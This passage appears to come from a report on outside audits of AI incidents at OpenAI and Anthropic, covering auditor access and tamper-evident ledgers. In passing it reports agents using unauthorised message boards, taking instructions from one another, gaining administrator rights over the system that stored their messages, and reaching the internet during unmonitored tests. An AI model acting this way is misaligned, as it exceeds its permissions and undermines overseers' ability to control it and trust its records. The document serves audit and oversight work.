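Together, the inquiries indicate what an outside auditor needs beyond transcripts:

- **The model that acted, in a form she can run.** Without it, she can't resample, and she can't test what the reasoning says.
- **Records from before and after the incident.** OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May. Whether the attack was part of a broader pattern was therefore outside its scope.
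- **Training data, training tasks and saved copies of the model.** How the behaviour arose in training was also outside the scope of the OpenAI inquiry. One researcher there said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from one another, but the investigators couldn't follow this up.
- **People who know how the records came about.** Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. In their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, received a much broader set and substantially revised their report.
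- **The right to publish.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited the number of original reasoning excerpts to 30. The investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without the report saying so. They also admit that some of their editing decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

Anthropic's agreement with METR about its own four incidents goes further. It gives METR an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and access to employees, who may share confidential information. METR's usual access had been much narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on an internal company report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but didn't remove anything.

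### What a ledger would have changed

A tamper-evident ledger would have settled some doubts in the OpenAI inquiry. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but they can't rule it out. If someone outside OpenAI had received a hash of the board every hour, the investigators could have checked whether any message covered by those hashes had later been changed. They also had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. With hashes from the time of the runs, they could have confirmed that nobody had removed anything since.

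A program outside the agents' reach that logged each action as it happened could also have supplied the missing timestamps and some of the missing activity. An ordinary log, stored safely, would have done the same.

For Anthropic, a register of every test run would have helped more than hashes. The company could have compared its list of 141,000 transcripts with the register to see which runs it had left out. But the register would have had to record whether each run could actually reach the internet. If it had copied the setting from the test's instructions, it would have wrongly listed every run in the four incidents as having "no internet access", and the hashes would not have revealed the error.

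Keeping a ledger also doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. Anthropic had the transcript of the January incident for about seven months before discovering what it contained. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the summer's incidents was that nobody was monitoring the tests. A monitor that stops a run when it reaches the internet would have prevented harm that a ledger could only have recorded.

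A ledger wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's mistake in July either. The company took the models' stated beliefs as the cause of their actions, and a hash would only have confirmed that the models had written those words. Anthropic corrected the mistake by changing the transcripts and running the models again. At OpenAI, a ledger could have held a hash of the research model's weights, but the investigators would still have needed OpenAI to let them run the model.
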